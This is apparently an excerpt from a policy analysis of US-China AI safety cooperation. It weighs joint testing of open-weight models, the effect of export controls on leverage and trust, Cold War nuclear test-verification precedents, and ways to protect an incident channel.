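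A joint test needs a model that both sides can run. Open-weight models work well because neither government has to give the other access to a company's servers. American and Chinese testers could each download OpenAI's gpt-oss and a GLM model and run the same public cyber benchmark, first separately and then together.

The network of institutes has already run joint tests among friendly countries. In the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1. A later one covered models from Mistral and Google in ten languages, including Mandarin. The institutes learned that small differences in method could change the results. Japan's institute, for instance, at first badly underrated GLM-5.3 because of the settings it used. If a Chinese institute had made the same mistake with an American model, US officials might have suspected manipulation.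 Joint tests would help the two sides tell mistakes from bad faith.

US export controls are an obstacle even to cooperation on safety tests. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which belongs to China's safety association, has been on the US Entity List since March 2025. The controls don't cover published methods, but an American tester would normally need a license to send the academy unpublished software. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could solve this with a narrow license for agreed safety tests.

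### Whether export controls give leverage

People who see export controls as leverage imagine a trade in which Washington allows China more or better chips and Beijing accepts inspections or tests in return. No such offer appears in the published accounts of the three meetings. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy and that Chinese companies had ordered few. Beijing had held back imports, so it is unlikely to make large concessions to get more of them.

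Export controls can win concessions, as the 2025 truce over rare earths showed. But in that truce each side traded one export control for another, and neither accepted a limit on AI. A deal that exchanged access to chips for safety commitments would require the United States to relax controls it considers vital, and China to believe that a later US president wouldn't restore them.

The order of events also leaves it unclear whether chip controls gave Washington leverage. China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel after almost four years of controls, and that pressure may have contributed. But it had already signed the Bletchley Declaration and sent officials to Geneva, and it wants a larger role in global rules. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times claim that Washington asked for the September talks because it feared losing its lead. A clearer sign of leverage would be a concession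 that Beijing had previously refused to make and that officials said was linked to chips.

Export controls may also make verification harder. Nvidia and its suppliers know roughly how many chips they have made, so inspectors could compare that number with what China declares. As Chinese developers switch to Huawei, more of China's computing power will come from factories whose output foreigners can only estimate. Washington would then have less to offer China in an agreement and would find it harder to check whether China was complying.

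### Whether they destroy trust

Trump and Xi began the talks shortly after American accusations of theft and met on the day a new chip rule took effect. This is good evidence that export controls do not make cooperation impossible. However, the talks have so far required little of either side, since a dialogue and a phone line require much less trust than allowing a foreign inspector into a data center.

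The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate delayed its approval for 16 years, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and a month later American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. One method used a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and scientists calculated the size of the explosion from the wave's speed. The treaty entered into force in December 1990.

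Throughout this period, Western countries used a committee known as CoCom to restrict exports of advanced computers to the Soviet Union. Even enemies with thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other can therefore cooperate on technical matters while export controls remain in place.

The comparison with nuclear arms control has limits. A large nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometers away, while a training run looks much like any other work in a data center. Private companies own most of the leading models, whereas the two superpowers owned their bombs. Testers can also disagree about how dangerous a model is, but the size of an explosion is a physical quantity. The most important difference is that US export controls restrict the chips that an AI agreement would count, while the CoCom controls did not restrict nuclear bombs. An inspection that reassures one side about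 safety could therefore help the other enforce its embargo.

Location checks might have become a neutral tool, but they have already damaged trust because Beijing first heard of them as a way to catch Chinese buyers. Distrust could also harm the safety dialogue. Former US officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. They may have wanted to persuade American skeptics, but a Chinese official who reads this has a reason to say less at the next session. Export controls leave room for some cooperation, but they make Beijing suspicious of the methods a serious agreement would need.

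### Whether technical cooperation can continue regardless

Some cooperation hardly depends on politics. Scientists can publish test methods, and either government can test the other country's open-weight models without asking permission. China revised its AI safety framework in September, and American testers can read the new version. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that it updates the framework's classification of risks and its advice on countermeasures.

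Official cooperation is more fragile. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of US arms sales to Taiwan. Biden and Xi still issued their statement on nuclear weapons four months later, but regular work between experts stopped. Such work depends on support from political leaders, as in 1988, when US and Soviet scientists could measure each other's nuclear explosions because Reagan and Gorbachev wanted them to.

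The AI dialogue may be especially vulnerable to tariff disputes because it began inside the trade talks, though that origin also gives it access to senior officials and a regular schedule. The trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, and Trump and Xi are expected to discuss it in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The two governments could protect the incident channel by giving it permanent staff, a written definition of an incident and a promise to answer during other disputes. They could also let their testing institutes meet separately. A joint test of two published models would cost little and expose no secrets, so a refusal would suggest that the obstacle is political rather than technical.
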